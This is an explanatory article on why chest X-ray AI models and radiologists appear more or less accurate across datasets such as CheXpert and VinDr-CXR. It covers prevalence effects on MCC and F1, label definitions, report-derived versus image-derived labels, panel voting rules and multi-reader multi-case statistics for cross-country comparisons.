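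The results by training level suggest that simply comparing readers by country could mislead. Kappa across the 14 labels rose from 0.68 among second-year residents to 0.79 among attending and staff radiologists, who made up fewer than half of the readers. A country that contributed mostly residents would therefore seem to have less consistent radiologists. Agreement with the original Stanford reports, however, was lowest among attending and staff radiologists (61.4%) and highest among fellows (71.2%).

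Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear labels. Fractures and "pleural other" were both rare, but fractures were easy to define and had a kappa of 0.70. Kappa for "pleural other" was 0.23 because readers tended to name the specific abnormality, such as thickening or a plaque, rather than use the umbrella term.

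## Why can CheXpert, VinDr-CXR and similar datasets give different answers?

Vague labels such as "pleural other" are one of several reasons the same model can look strong on one dataset and weak on another. In *HarMoE*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, including their own model of the same name. They trained HarMoE on 873,000 images from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, after merging the four datasets' labels into one list of 229 conditions. They tested it on held-out CheXpert images and on VinDr-CXR, which it had not been trained on. All thirteen models had a lower AUC on VinDr-CXR than on CheXpert. The table shows five of them.

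| Model | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on VinDr-CXR | MCC on CheXpert | MCC on VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarMoE | 0.926 | 0.753 | 0.603 | 0.269 |
| MedKLIP | 0.911 | 0.604 | 0.581 | 0.160 |
| RadZero | 0.902 | 0.749 | 0.551 | 0.284 |
| CheXzero | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.554 | 0.191 |
| BioViL-T | 0.827 | 0.664 | 0.451 | 0.180 |

The order of the models changed too. MedKLIP had the third-highest AUC on CheXpert and the tenth-highest on VinDr-CXR, where BioViL-T overtook it.

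HarMoE's training on other CheXpert images can't be the main reason for the gap, because CheXzero trained only on Boston X-rays and its AUC fell more between the two datasets (0.217, compared with 0.173 for HarMoE).

### Prevalence

Prevalence affects MCC and F1 but not AUC. To see by how much, write each cell of the table of right and wrong answers as a share of all patients. Let p be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity:

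TP = p × Se, FN = p × (1 − Se), FP = (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), TN = (1 − p) × Sp

The top line of the MCC formula, TP × TN − FP × FN, then simplifies to p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1). The four sums under the square root become p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, where q is the share of patients whom the reader calls positive. Dividing gives:

MCC = (Se + Sp − 1) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))], with q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

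Suppose a model detects pleural effusion with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 in every dataset, and a stricter radiologist has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. The table shows their scores at three real prevalences. The middle row uses the prevalence in CheXpert's 500 test studies, where *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) reports 104 effusions.

| Prevalence of effusion | Model's MCC | Radiologist's MCC | Model's F1 | Radiologist's F1 |
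|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (CheXpert training set) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 20.8% (CheXpert test set) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 3.7% (VinDr-CXR test set) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

When 40% of patients have an effusion, the model calls 40% of patients positive, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.75. When 3.7% have one, the model calls 12.8% positive, and only a quarter of those patients have an effusion. Its MCC falls to 0.42, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

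By MCC or F1, the model beats the radiologist at 40% prevalence but clearly loses at 3.7%. The 40% figure exaggerates the contrast between the two datasets, because researchers compare models with radiologists on the test set, where prevalence is about 20%. At that prevalence, the radiologist is already slightly ahead.

The same effect could explain about half of HarMoE's fall in MCC. If the model's scores for patients with and without a finding formed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.926, its best possible MCC would fall by 0.18, from about 0.65 at a prevalence of 20.8% to 0.47 at 3.7%. Luo and colleagues measured a fall of 0.33. The estimate is rough because it uses one finding to represent an average over many. It also doesn't explain the lower AUC.

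### The findings in the average

CheXpert results are usually an average over the same five findings, including edema. That average cannot be calculated on VinDr-CXR's test set because none of its images shows edema, so Luo and colleagues must have averaged a different set of findings for VinDr-CXR.

Leaving out edema alone changes the mean AUC little. In the validation results of Irvin and colleagues, the best AUCs average 0.906 for all five findings and 0.897 without edema. Adding harder findings has a larger effect. CheXNeXt, the Stanford model tested on NIH images, had a mean AUC of 0.882 on the usual five findings, which falls to 0.847 when pneumonia, fibrosis, hiatal hernia and emphysema are added.

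VinDr-CXR also has many rare labels. In Nguyen and colleagues' published counts, six labels have between two and nine positive test images each: clavicle fracture, lung cyst, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, emphysema, enlarged pulmonary artery and lung cavity. With only two positive images, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.2, so it could easily have come out at 0.55 or 0.95. A plain mean across labels gives that AUC the same weight as the one for cardiomegaly, which has 309 positive images.

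Different lists of findings may also explain why published results on the same dataset differ. Chapagai and colleagues' NIH-trained network had a mean AUC of 0.893 on ten of VinDr-CXR's findings, while HarMoE, a newer model with far more training data, scored 0.753 on VinDr-CXR. The scores probably differ because Luo and colleagues' average for HarMoE includes labels that are harder, rarer or unfamiliar to the model, not because HarMoE is so much worse at reading Vietnamese X-rays.

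### What "infiltration", "lung opacity" and "pneumonia" cover

To test a model on another dataset, researchers have to decide which of its outputs corresponds to which label. This is easy for pleural effusion but hard for words that describe a whitish area in the lung. The table below shows how often three of these labels are positive. The figures for ChestX-ray14, PadChest and the RSNA challenge come from counts in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020). The RSNA challenge was a competition for which radiologists relabelled NIH images.

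| Collection | Infiltration | Lung opacity | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, training studies | No label | 49.4% | 2.4% |
| ChestX-ray14, one image per patient | 11.7% | No label | 0.5% |
| PadChest, one image per patient | 7.1% | No matching label | 3.3% |
| RSNA challenge | No label | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| VinDr-CXR, test images | 1.9% | 2.8% | 8.2% |

The RSNA row has the same figure twice because the challenge covered only lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues used its labels for pneumonia as well. A model trained to detect pneumonia from those labels would learn to flag almost any opacity. By contrast, Irvin and colleagues meant CheXpert's pneumonia label for images that suggest infection as the main diagnosis.

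Lung opacity is an umbrella term in CheXpert and a narrow one in VinDr-CXR. Suppose a model applies CheXpert's definition perfectly and flags every VinDr-CXR test image labeled with lung opacity (84 images), consolidation (96) or infiltration (58). If no image has two of these labels, the model flags 238 images, and 154 of them are false positives under VinDr-CXR's labels. Its positive predictive value would be 35% and its MCC 0.58, even though every prediction is correct under CheXpert's definition. Its AUC would still be about 0.97, because the 154 false positives are a small share of the 2,916 images without the narrow label. A difference in definition can therefore greatly lower positive predictive value and MCC while barely affecting AUC.

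VinDr-CXR's "infiltration" label has no clear counterpart in CheXpert, whose labels follow the glossary of the Fleischner Society, a chest imaging organisation, where possible. A researcher testing a CheXpert-trained model on VinDr-CXR must either compare the model's lung opacity or consolidation output with the infiltration label, or drop the label. VinDr-CXR also has a separate tuberculosis label, positive in 164 test images, which CheXpert lacks. If a CheXpert-trained model detects signs of infection in one of these images, it may report pneumonia and be marked wrong.

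Radiologists also normally use the patient's history to choose between "consolidation" and "lung opacity". The senior radiologist who settled disagreements for Fytas and colleagues in Cambridge explained that consolidation means air spaces filled with something, such as pus, fluid or blood, while lung opacity only describes a denser area. Without the history, one reader may mark the general term and another the specific one for the same shadow.

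### Labels from reports and labels from images

CheXpert's test set lets researchers check directly how much the source of a label matters. A panel of five radiologists labelled the images from 500 studies, and another radiologist labelled the same studies from the impression sections of their reports, without seeing the images. Jain and colleagues compared the two sets of labels.

| Finding | Positive on the image | Of these, negative in the report | Negative on the image but positive in the report | F1 between the two |
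|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 | 0.23–0.60 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 101 | 15 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 | 50 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 223 | 5 | 0.09–0.21 |

The higher F1 in each range is the score if every uncertain report label is counted as matching the image label, and the lower one is the score if none are. A model that exactly matched the panel's cardiomegaly labels would therefore score at most 0.46 against the reports.

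A board-certified radiologist reviewed the disagreements between labels taken from reports and labels a panel gave the images, and found that the reasons varied by finding. Reports often leave out an enlarged heart in intensive care, where patients have many X-rays in a row and only a change is worth mentioning. For effusion and edema, the reports were positive where the panel was negative. The radiologist writing the report could see earlier films and used phrases such as "some residual" or "nearly resolved", while the panel saw only a faint trace on one image. For lung opacity and enlarged cardiomediastinum, the gap comes partly from the labeling instructions. The radiologist who labeled the reports had to mark only the most specific finding, so a report of edema did not also count as lung opacity.

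Prevalence also depends on whether labels come from the images or the reports. On the same 500 studies, 21% have an effusion when labelled from the images and up to 32% when labelled from the reports. This difference and repeat examinations help explain why effusion is more common in CheXpert's training set than in its test set.

Fytas and colleagues found gaps of a similar size in Cambridge, with different readers. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the report, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative on the image. Atelectasis was mostly missing from the reports, as at Stanford. For consolidation, 63% of the positive report labels were negative on the image.

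They also tested how the reference standard affects model comparisons by switching from image labels to report labels while keeping the images and models the same. The mean AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for consolidation and from 0.77 to about 0.74 for lung opacity. The ranking of the models hardly changed for pleural effusion (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order). For atelectasis, the two reference standards gave almost unrelated rankings (0.21) of the vision-language models that the team had fine-tuned on local data. A hospital choosing the best of these models for atelectasis could pick a different one depending on where the labels came from.

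Two sets of report labels can also disagree. Fytas and colleagues labelled the findings and impression sections of the same MIMIC-CXR reports separately, and the average kappa between them was only 0.31 for the four findings they studied. Labels also depend on the software used. Cohen and colleagues note that two programs disagreed on only 0.6% of MIMIC-CXR's fracture labels, but fractures are rare, and in their own counts one program found 972 and the other 696.

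Jain and colleagues tried to improve the labels taken from reports without having radiologists read more images. They trained an image model on CheXpert, ran it on MIMIC-CXR, and then trained a language model, VisualCheXbert, to predict the image model's answers from the text of each report. VisualCheXbert agreed with CheXpert's panel better than the original labeller did, by 0.14 in average F1, and better than the radiologist who had labelled the reports. This makes it useful for producing training data, but it is less suitable as a reference standard for testing because its labels partly reproduce the image model's tendencies and could favour similar models.

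### How a panel reaches its answer

Two groups of radiologists can label the same images differently if the rules for combining their answers differ. CheXpert uses a vote of five radiologists, while in VinDr-CXR two senior radiologists review three reads.

Suppose each reader independently notices a faint finding in 35% of the images that have it. At least three of five readers will mark it in 24% of those images, at least two of three in 28%, and at least one of three in 73%. If the senior radiologists accept every mark made by any of the three readers, their review would produce 2.6 times as many positive labels as a majority vote of three.

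The prevalence of pneumonia rose from 3.1% in VinDr-CXR's training set, which uses the majority vote of three readers, to 8.2% in its test set, which senior radiologists reviewed. The prevalence of atelectasis rose sevenfold. For review of the readers' labels alone to explain that, each reader would have to miss about six cases in seven, which seems too many for experienced radiologists. The senior radiologists may also have added cases that all three readers had missed. Pleural effusion is easier to see, and its prevalence hardly changed (4.2% to 3.7%).

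In Fytas and colleagues' data, a senior colleague settled disagreements between two Cambridge radiologists and, for atelectasis, accepted nearly everything that either had marked. The final labels had a kappa of about 0.90 with a rule that accepted a finding if either radiologist had marked it, but only 0.21 with a rule that required both to agree.

The datasets also handle uncertain findings differently. CheXpert counted "uncertain likely" as positive, whereas VinDr-CXR's released labels have no uncertain grades, so each reader had to decide whether to mark a doubtful finding. Across the 12 findings in Cambridge, the image labels included 794 positives and 248 uncertain cases. Counting all the uncertain cases as positive would have raised the number of positives by 31%. Fytas and colleagues instead excluded them when scoring the models, which removes some of the hardest images.

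### The patients

VinDr-CXR's test patients are mostly young and healthy. In CheXpert's test set, only 62 of the 500 studies have no finding, and 261 show a tube, pacemaker or other device.

A dataset with more healthy patients tends to give a higher AUC, because they are easier to distinguish from patients with the disease. Suppose a model's scores for effusion average 0 in healthy patients, 1 in patients with some other abnormality and 2 in patients with an effusion, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Its AUC is 0.92 for separating effusions from healthy patients and 0.76 for separating them from other abnormalities. About 71% of the VinDr-CXR test images without an effusion have no finding, compared with 16% in CheXpert. With these proportions, the same model would have an AUC of 0.87 on VinDr-CXR and 0.79 on CheXpert.

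This is the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found, so easier patients did not fully offset whatever lowered the AUC on VinDr-CXR. It does fit the results of Chapagai and colleagues, whose first network did better in Hanoi than at the NIH.

The patients who have a finding also differ between datasets, which can shift the result in the opposite direction. Patients well enough to stand for a PA view may have smaller effusions, which are easier to miss. In an AP view, the heart lies further from the detector and looks larger, so a model that learned cardiomegaly mostly from bedside images could set the wrong threshold for standing patients. Neither dataset's published totals are enough to separate these effects from those of the labels.

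### Do the labels change, or the images?

Cohen and colleagues argue that models lose accuracy on new datasets because of changes in the labels rather than the images. They trained the same type of network separately on ChestX-ray14, PadChest, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, using one frontal image per patient, and tested each version on the other collections. They used more than 200,000 images and 18 labels shared by at least some of the collections.

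Cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion transferred best, and atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity transferred reasonably well. Infiltration was the worst, and pneumonia also did badly whenever the comparison included NIH images. Cohen and colleagues reason that a new scanner or a different group of patients would affect all the findings, since the model reads them from the same images. If more than half of the findings transfer well and the others fail, differences in what the labels mean are a more likely cause.

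Cohen and colleagues compared labels for identical images, using the NIH images that the RSNA and Google teams had relabelled. Agreement with the original NIH labels was poor, with an F1 as low as 0.10 for pneumonia. They also trained one network with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding, and added a penalty that pushed the outputs for the same finding to become alike. The outputs for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed between datasets.

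The relabelled images are the most direct evidence, because only the labels change. However, the F1 of 0.10 is weak evidence of mistakes in the NIH labels. The new "pneumonia" label was the RSNA challenge's lung opacity label, which is positive in 31.6% of the images, while pneumonia is positive in about 1.2% of all the NIH images. Even if every one of those pneumonias also counted as an opacity, F1 would be only 0.07. The low score is mostly due to one label being much broader than the other, which supports the argument that definitions change between datasets.

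The argument from uneven results is weaker, since a change in the images can also affect some findings more than others. When Rajpurkar and colleagues tested models on phone photographs, only the images changed, but MCC fell more for cardiomegaly than for other findings. Cohen and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. An enlarged heart or a large effusion is still obvious at that size, while a nodule or a fracture may nearly vanish. Most of the findings that transferred well are large, and several of those that stayed apart in the network are small or subtle. Size could therefore explain part of the pattern that Cohen and colleagues attribute to the labels.

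The most striking result is for infiltration, which Cohen and colleagues describe as "inverted" between PadChest and the NIH. Taken literally, this means that a model trained on one collection ranked the other's images worse than chance. Poor image quality alone can't explain this, because it only pushes the AUC towards 0.5. A difference in what the label means could explain it, because PadChest's labels come from Spanish reports and the NIH's from English ones, and radiologists in Alicante and near Washington may use the word for different shadows. A shortcut could also produce an inverted result. If infiltration is more common in bedside images at one hospital and less common in them at another, a model that relies on the type of image will rank the second hospital's patients backwards. To test this, radiologists would need to label images from both hospitals using one definition, and Cohen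 and colleagues had only the original labels.

More recent work shows that the images differ in ways that models pick up. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each one placed closest to a given X-ray. How much two models agreed depended more on the source dataset and the view than on the findings. Zech and colleagues' network also picked up differences between sources, identifying an image's hospital almost perfectly. Neither result proves that these differences cause diagnostic errors, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no significant link between the models' agreement and their accuracy.

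Luo and colleagues' experiments show how much dataset-specific patterns can hurt performance. During training, HarMoE has a small separate component for each of its four source datasets, which absorbs that dataset's peculiarities. The team removes these components before testing. When the model was trained without them, its AUC was slightly higher on ChestX-ray14 (0.822 instead of 0.810) but fell from 0.753 to 0.667 on VinDr-CXR. The components absorb both scanner differences and labelling habits, so the experiment can't show which does more harm.

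A rough comparison suggests that the source of the labels and the hospital both matter. Changing only the source of the labels shifted Fytas and colleagues' mean AUCs by 0.03 to 0.06. That is a quarter to a half of the 0.12 that Pooch and colleagues' network lost on CheXpert when it was trained on NIH images, although the first change was from image to report labels within one hospital and the second was between hospitals. Cohen and colleagues reset each model's threshold on the test data, so their study could not detect misplaced thresholds, the main problem with edema in Chapagai and colleagues' test at Stanford.

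Cohen and colleagues recommend naming each output after its training data, for example "NIH pneumonia", so that doctors don't assume it matches their own idea of the disease. This is sensible whether the drop in performance comes mostly from labelling or from differences in scanners and patients. They also advise against fine-tuning on local data, because the model may only learn local labelling habits. That advice is too strong if scanners and patients cause part of the drop, because local data can help with those differences.

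### CheXzero at 0.889 and 0.56

Two teams can report very different results for the same model on the same dataset. Tiu and colleagues reported a mean AUC of 0.889 for CheXzero on CheXpert's five usual findings. Bouaziz and colleagues ran it again in 2026 and reported 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Several details of the new test differ from the original, but most are too small to explain a drop of 0.33.

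- The labels differ. Bouaziz and colleagues counted uncertain labels as negative. CheXpert's public radiologist labels contain only yes and no, so they must have used labels from reports. In Cambridge, this kind of switch changed the mean AUC by at most 0.06.
- Tiu and colleagues combined ten versions of CheXzero. Using one version would lower the result, but their best single version was only a little less accurate than the combination.
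- Bouaziz and colleagues squeezed every image into a square without keeping its proportions and rescaled the pixel values in their own way. A model that receives pixel values on an unfamiliar scale can fail badly.
- Their protocol also excludes images with missing labels. Few reports mention all five findings, so this could leave a small and unusual set of patients.

The strongest reason to doubt the low CheXzero score is that almost every model in the same supplement did badly on CheXpert. Thirteen other networks had mean AUCs between 0.483 and 0.514 across CheXpert's 14 labels, and CXR-CLIP, another vision-language model, scored 0.58. Yet Bouaziz and colleagues' own networks reached 0.82 to 0.88 on CheXpert in their main experiment. A fault in the supplementary tests, such as images matched to the wrong labels, would explain these results better than all thirteen networks failing to learn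 anything. Bouaziz and colleagues present the CheXzero figure only as context and draw no conclusions from it. Luo and colleagues' independent test gave 0.890, so the original result is almost certainly correct.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result for models like CheXzero, which compare an image with a short text. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a test of four such models on tuberculosis X-rays, using five styles of prompt with the same images and labels. On the TBX11K collection, the AUC of one model, CheXficient, ranged from 0.622 to 0.835. It scored higher than two medical models, MedSigLIP (0.795) and BioMedCLIP (0.717), when prompts were written in the style of a report, but lower than both (0.738 and 0.734) when prompts asked whether the disease was present. The effect was smaller elsewhere. On X-rays from Montgomery County in the United States, for example,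 MedSigLIP's AUC stayed between 0.940 and 0.976.

Smaller discrepancies are common. *SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also compares several of the models that Luo and colleagues tested. The two teams report nearly the same AUC for RadZero on CheXpert (0.900 and 0.902), but not for the others in this table.

| Model and dataset | AUC in Yoon and colleagues | AUC in Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
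| KAD on CheXpert | 0.905 | 0.871 |
| MedKLIP on CheXpert | 0.879 | 0.911 |
| GLoRIA on CheXpert | 0.750 | 0.664 |
| MedKLIP on OpenI (Indiana) | 0.759 | 0.588 |

KAD is better than MedKLIP on CheXpert in one comparison and worse in the other. Yoon and colleagues point out that CheXpert's test set has only 500 cases, and that the model with the highest AUC on it, CARZero, does not lead on the larger datasets. A difference of 0.03 between two models on CheXpert is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless one team tested both in the same way.

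### How to recognise each cause

| Cause | Measures affected | Direction | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | MCC, F1 and positive predictive value, but not AUC | Usually lower where the finding is rarer | Recalculate the scores at one common prevalence from sensitivity and specificity |
| Findings in the average | Every averaged score | Lower when the list includes harder findings, and noisier when it includes rare ones | Compare the same findings one by one, with the number of positive cases for each |
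| Label mapping | Mainly MCC, F1 and positive predictive value, sometimes AUC | Lower when the model learned a broader or narrower meaning | Look at which other labels the false alarms have, and score again with related labels merged |
| Labels from reports instead of images | All, including the ranking of models | Either way, depending on the finding | Score the same images against both kinds of label |
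| Panel rule and uncertain answers | Prevalence, and through it MCC and F1, as well as sensitivity and specificity | More positive labels after a review or when "likely" counts as yes | Apply several rules to the separate reads and compare the results |
| Case mix | AUC, sensitivity and specificity | Higher AUC with many healthy patients, lower sensitivity with mild disease | Score healthy and otherwise abnormal patients separately, and split the results by view and age |
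| Images and shortcuts | AUC, and results at a fixed threshold | Usually lower on new data, higher where a shortcut still works | Train a network to identify the source of each image, and check whether scores shift between sources |
| Test protocol | All | Usually lower when the preprocessing or prompt does not suit the model | Reproduce a published result on its original dataset before testing on a new one |

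## How should a comparison across countries be designed and tested?

Researchers can remove or measure most of these causes if they plan for them before collecting any images. Suppose a team wants to know whether a chest X-ray model that matches radiologists in the United States also matches them in Vietnam. The team could ask whether the model is about as accurate as radiologists in each country, or whether the gap in accuracy between the model and radiologists differs between the two countries. Measuring that difference as precisely as the gap in one country takes about twice as many cases in each country, because chance affects the results in both. Before anyone reads an X-ray, the team should publish which question it is asking, which abnormalities it will test for, the version of the model, the measure of accuracy, and the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

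### Consecutive or enriched cases

A test set of consecutive patients, like the one in the Danish study of commercial tools, reflects each hospital's real case mix but contains few examples of rare findings. Nguyen and colleagues drew VinDr-CXR's 3,000 test images at random, and only 18 show a pneumothorax. A model that detects 15 of them has a sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 94%.

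Comparing that model with a radiologist on the same images is no easier. Suppose the radiologist finds 13 pneumothoraces, and the model finds the same 13 and two more. Even if the two were equally sensitive, one of them would find both of the disputed cases half the time. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, the model would have to find six pneumothoraces that the radiologist missed, without missing any that the radiologist found. To estimate a sensitivity of 83% to within five percentage points, the team would need about 213 pneumothoraces, or roughly 35,500 random X-rays at VinDr-CXR's prevalence. At the CheXNeXt study's pace of 34 seconds per X-ray, each reader would need about 335 hours.

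Adding hospitals does not necessarily improve a comparison across countries, because some may have few patients with the condition. The four hospitals in the Turkish and Bulgarian study had 940 patients but only 21 pneumothoraces, of which 17 were in Izmir, three in Sofia, one in Ankara and none in Istanbul. Basar and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from 71% to 97%, but this mostly reflects the product's results in Izmir. The product found all three pneumothoraces in Sofia, but with so few cases its true sensitivity there could be as low as 44%.

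A team can instead use a large random sample to test the model and a small enriched one for the radiologists. Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024) did this for an FDA-cleared product in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*. They ran the product on 20,000 randomly sampled American cases. They also had 24 doctors, six of them radiologists, read 238 cases with and without its help. Of these, 190 had an abnormality, and the team chose them so that each of eight categories had at least ten positive cases. The 20,000 cases came from 12 of the 15 sites that had supplied the training images, so they do not show how the product performs at a new hospital.

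In a two-country study, the enriched sets should have the same prevalence of each finding in both countries, so that differences in prevalence don't affect MCC and F1. They should also keep a realistic share of X-rays with other abnormalities, since most of the models' false positives occur on those images.

### Re-weighting an enriched test set

Researchers can partly correct for enrichment with inverse probability weighting, which counts each test image by the number of hospital images it represents. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 X-rays, and software finds a pneumothorax in the reports of 200. If a team tests 100 of these 200 and 200 of the other 9,800, each image from the first group counts as 2 and each image from the second counts as 49.

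A panel finds a pneumothorax in 80 of the 100 images with a positive report and in 2 of the other 200. The model detects 72 of the 80 and 1 of the 2. It raises 6 false alarms on the images with a positive report and 10 on the other 200.

| | In the test set | Weighted to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 27% | 2.6% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 75% |
| Specificity | 93% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 28% |

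The weighted figures are closer to what the hospital would see, but much less certain. The model's weighted sensitivity would be 94% if it had detected both pneumothoraces that the reports missed, and 56% if it had detected neither.

*Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) used this method to test a set of Google models on 1,962 images from ChestX-ray14 and 1,818 images from a hospital network in several Indian cities. The Indian set was enriched with positive cases and then re-weighted.

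| Finding | AUC, Indian hospitals (weighted) | AUC, ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.96) |
| Airspace opacity | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.93) | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.95) |
| Nodule or mass | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.77) | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |
| Fracture | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.92) | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.86) |

The models did much worse on nodules in India, but only the Indian results were weighted, so the gap reflects differences in both patients and methods. Weighting may have lowered the Indian figure by giving more influence to faint nodules that the reports had missed. A fair comparison would weight the results from both countries. The weights also represent only the hospital that supplied the images, so results weighted to match a Hanoi hospital's X-rays provide little evidence about performance at a rural clinic in Vietnam.

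### A reference standard independent of the readers

The correct answers should come from evidence that neither the model nor the benchmark radiologists had. The best evidence depends on the finding. A CT scan can confirm a pneumothorax or a nodule, a laboratory test can confirm tuberculosis, and years of follow-up can show whether a patient had cancer. If none of these is available, a separate panel can judge the image alongside the patient's earlier and later scans, as was done in Denmark.

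Using CT restricts the study to patients who had a scan, and they tend to be sicker than those who didn't. Doctors in one country may also order CT more readily than doctors in another. The scanned patients in the two countries can then differ even if the patients who have X-rays are similar.

CT also shows abnormalities that nobody could see on an X-ray, such as the nodules under 6 mm that Basar and colleagues left out. The radiologists who decided which abnormalities were visible on the X-ray had the CT to look at, which makes a faint shadow easier to find, and they did not measure how often they agreed. Each hospital had a separate team, so a difference between hospitals could come from the teams. A two-country study should have one panel, with members from both countries, judge all the cases. The study should report results both for everything on the CT and for only the abnormalities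 visible on the X-ray.

Panel members usually agree after discussing their disagreements. In Majkowska and colleagues' study, consensus rose from about 41% after the first read to almost 97% after discussion, according to Radiology Today's *AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. Discussion can help a panel recognize a difficult finding that only one member noticed. It can also persuade the others to accept a confident colleague's mistake, so high agreement does not prove that the labels are right.

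The panel and the readers need one written definition of each finding, with example images, in both languages, and should practise on images that are not in the test. Otherwise, vague categories can distort the results even when everyone sees the same abnormality. Anderson and colleagues counted a category as positive when at least two of three experts marked it. If two experts saw the same shadow but put it in different categories, neither category got a majority and the case counted as negative. They acknowledge that this may have made the measured sensitivity too high.

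### Who should read which cases

In *Varying performance in mammographic interpretation across two countries* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2016), 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean radiologists read the same 60 Australian mammograms. The Australians scored higher on a measure that rewards marking a cancer in the right place (p = 0.036), but the groups did not differ significantly in ROC results, sensitivity or specificity. The Singaporeans may have been less skilled or less used to Australian women's mammograms. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it included no mammograms from Singapore.

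Having both groups read cases from both countries can separate these explanations. If one group does better on both countries' images, it is probably more skilled. If each group does better on its own country's images, familiarity probably matters. If both groups do worse on one country's images, those images are harder. The prostate study with 62 readers from 20 countries could not separate these explanations because its readers saw scans only from the Netherlands and Norway.

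Radiologists' detection rates can depend heavily on which images they read. In Majkowska and colleagues' study, the same radiologists detected about 79% of pneumothoraces on the ChestX-ray14 images but only 52% on the other set, according to VentureBeat's *Google details AI that classifies chest X-rays with human-level accuracy*. If a different group had read each set, a reader might have concluded that one country's radiologists were much worse. Weighting could explain part of the gap if the 52% is a weighted figure.

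Having the same radiologists read every case also reduces the number of radiologists needed. For a comparison of two types of scan, Hillis and Schartz (2018) calculated in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* that eight radiologists reading 134 cases with both types would give the same statistical power as 20 radiologists, ten for each type, reading 135 cases. Their program also covers comparisons across countries, where each radiologist reads every case but each case belongs to only one country. If local radiologists can read only their own country's images, Hillis and Soh (2023) provide a method for groups of unequal size in *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis*, using the Australian and Singaporean data as their example.

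### Thresholds and answers

The team should fix the model's thresholds before the test. Anderson and colleagues used separate images to choose thresholds at which sensitivity and specificity were equal, then left them unchanged. In a two-country study, the team can first report the results at these fixed thresholds, then add a second set after recalibrating on other patients from the same hospital.

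In line with the FDA's guidance, radiologists should give a yes-or-no answer and a separate confidence score for each finding. The two can lead to different conclusions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), AI assistance modestly raised the readers' AUC but did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy.

### Why both readers and cases count

A study's result would change with a different sample of patients or a different group of radiologists. A multi-reader multi-case study accounts for both sources of variation. The most common methods for analysing such a study are the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method, published in 1992, and the Obuchowski-Rockette method, published in 1995.

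The Obuchowski-Rockette method starts with one score, usually an AUC, for each radiologist with each test, and splits it into parts:

score = overall average + effect of the test + radiologist's general skill + radiologist's particular response to that test + error

The errors in the radiologists' scores are correlated because they all read the same cases, so an unusually hard sample lowers every score. Researchers can estimate this correlation by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every AUC (the jackknife).

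The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method also leaves out one case at a time, but uses the results to give each case its own value:

value of a case = N × (AUC with all N cases) − (N − 1) × (AUC without that case)

It then runs a standard analysis of variance on these values, treating both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. Chakraborty's *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* criticises the method for treating the values as independent when they are not, but says the method works for AUCs calculated directly from the ratings. According to Hillis and Schartz, the method gives the same results as the Obuchowski-Rockette method when both use the jackknife and estimate the AUC in the same way.

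A comparison with one AI model is simpler, because the model has no spread between readers. Chakraborty, in *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, subtracts the model's score from each radiologist's and analyses the differences. His data come from nine radiologists and an older detection program that all read the same 200 mammograms, 80 of them with a cancer. The radiologists' average AUC was 0.849 and the program's was 0.817, a lead of 0.032. The uncertainty in that lead has two parts:

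variance of the lead = variance between radiologists / number of radiologists + covariance from shared cases = 0.000878 / 9 + 0.000924 = 0.00102

When the analysis counts both parts of the variation, the 95% interval for the radiologists' lead runs from −0.031 to 0.094, so the program might be just as good. Counting only the variation between radiologists narrows the interval to 0.009 to 0.055, which makes the radiologists appear clearly better.

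Many AI studies make the opposite mistake of resampling the cases thousands of times (bootstrapping) while keeping the same radiologists. *Docs are ROCs* criticises the CheXNeXt study for this because the resulting interval ignores differences between radiologists. The table gives the width of the interval for different study sizes, calculated from Chakraborty's figures on the assumption that the noise from cases is inversely proportional to the number of cases.

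| Radiologists | Cases | Interval from resampling cases only | Interval from readers and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | ±0.061 | ±0.063 |
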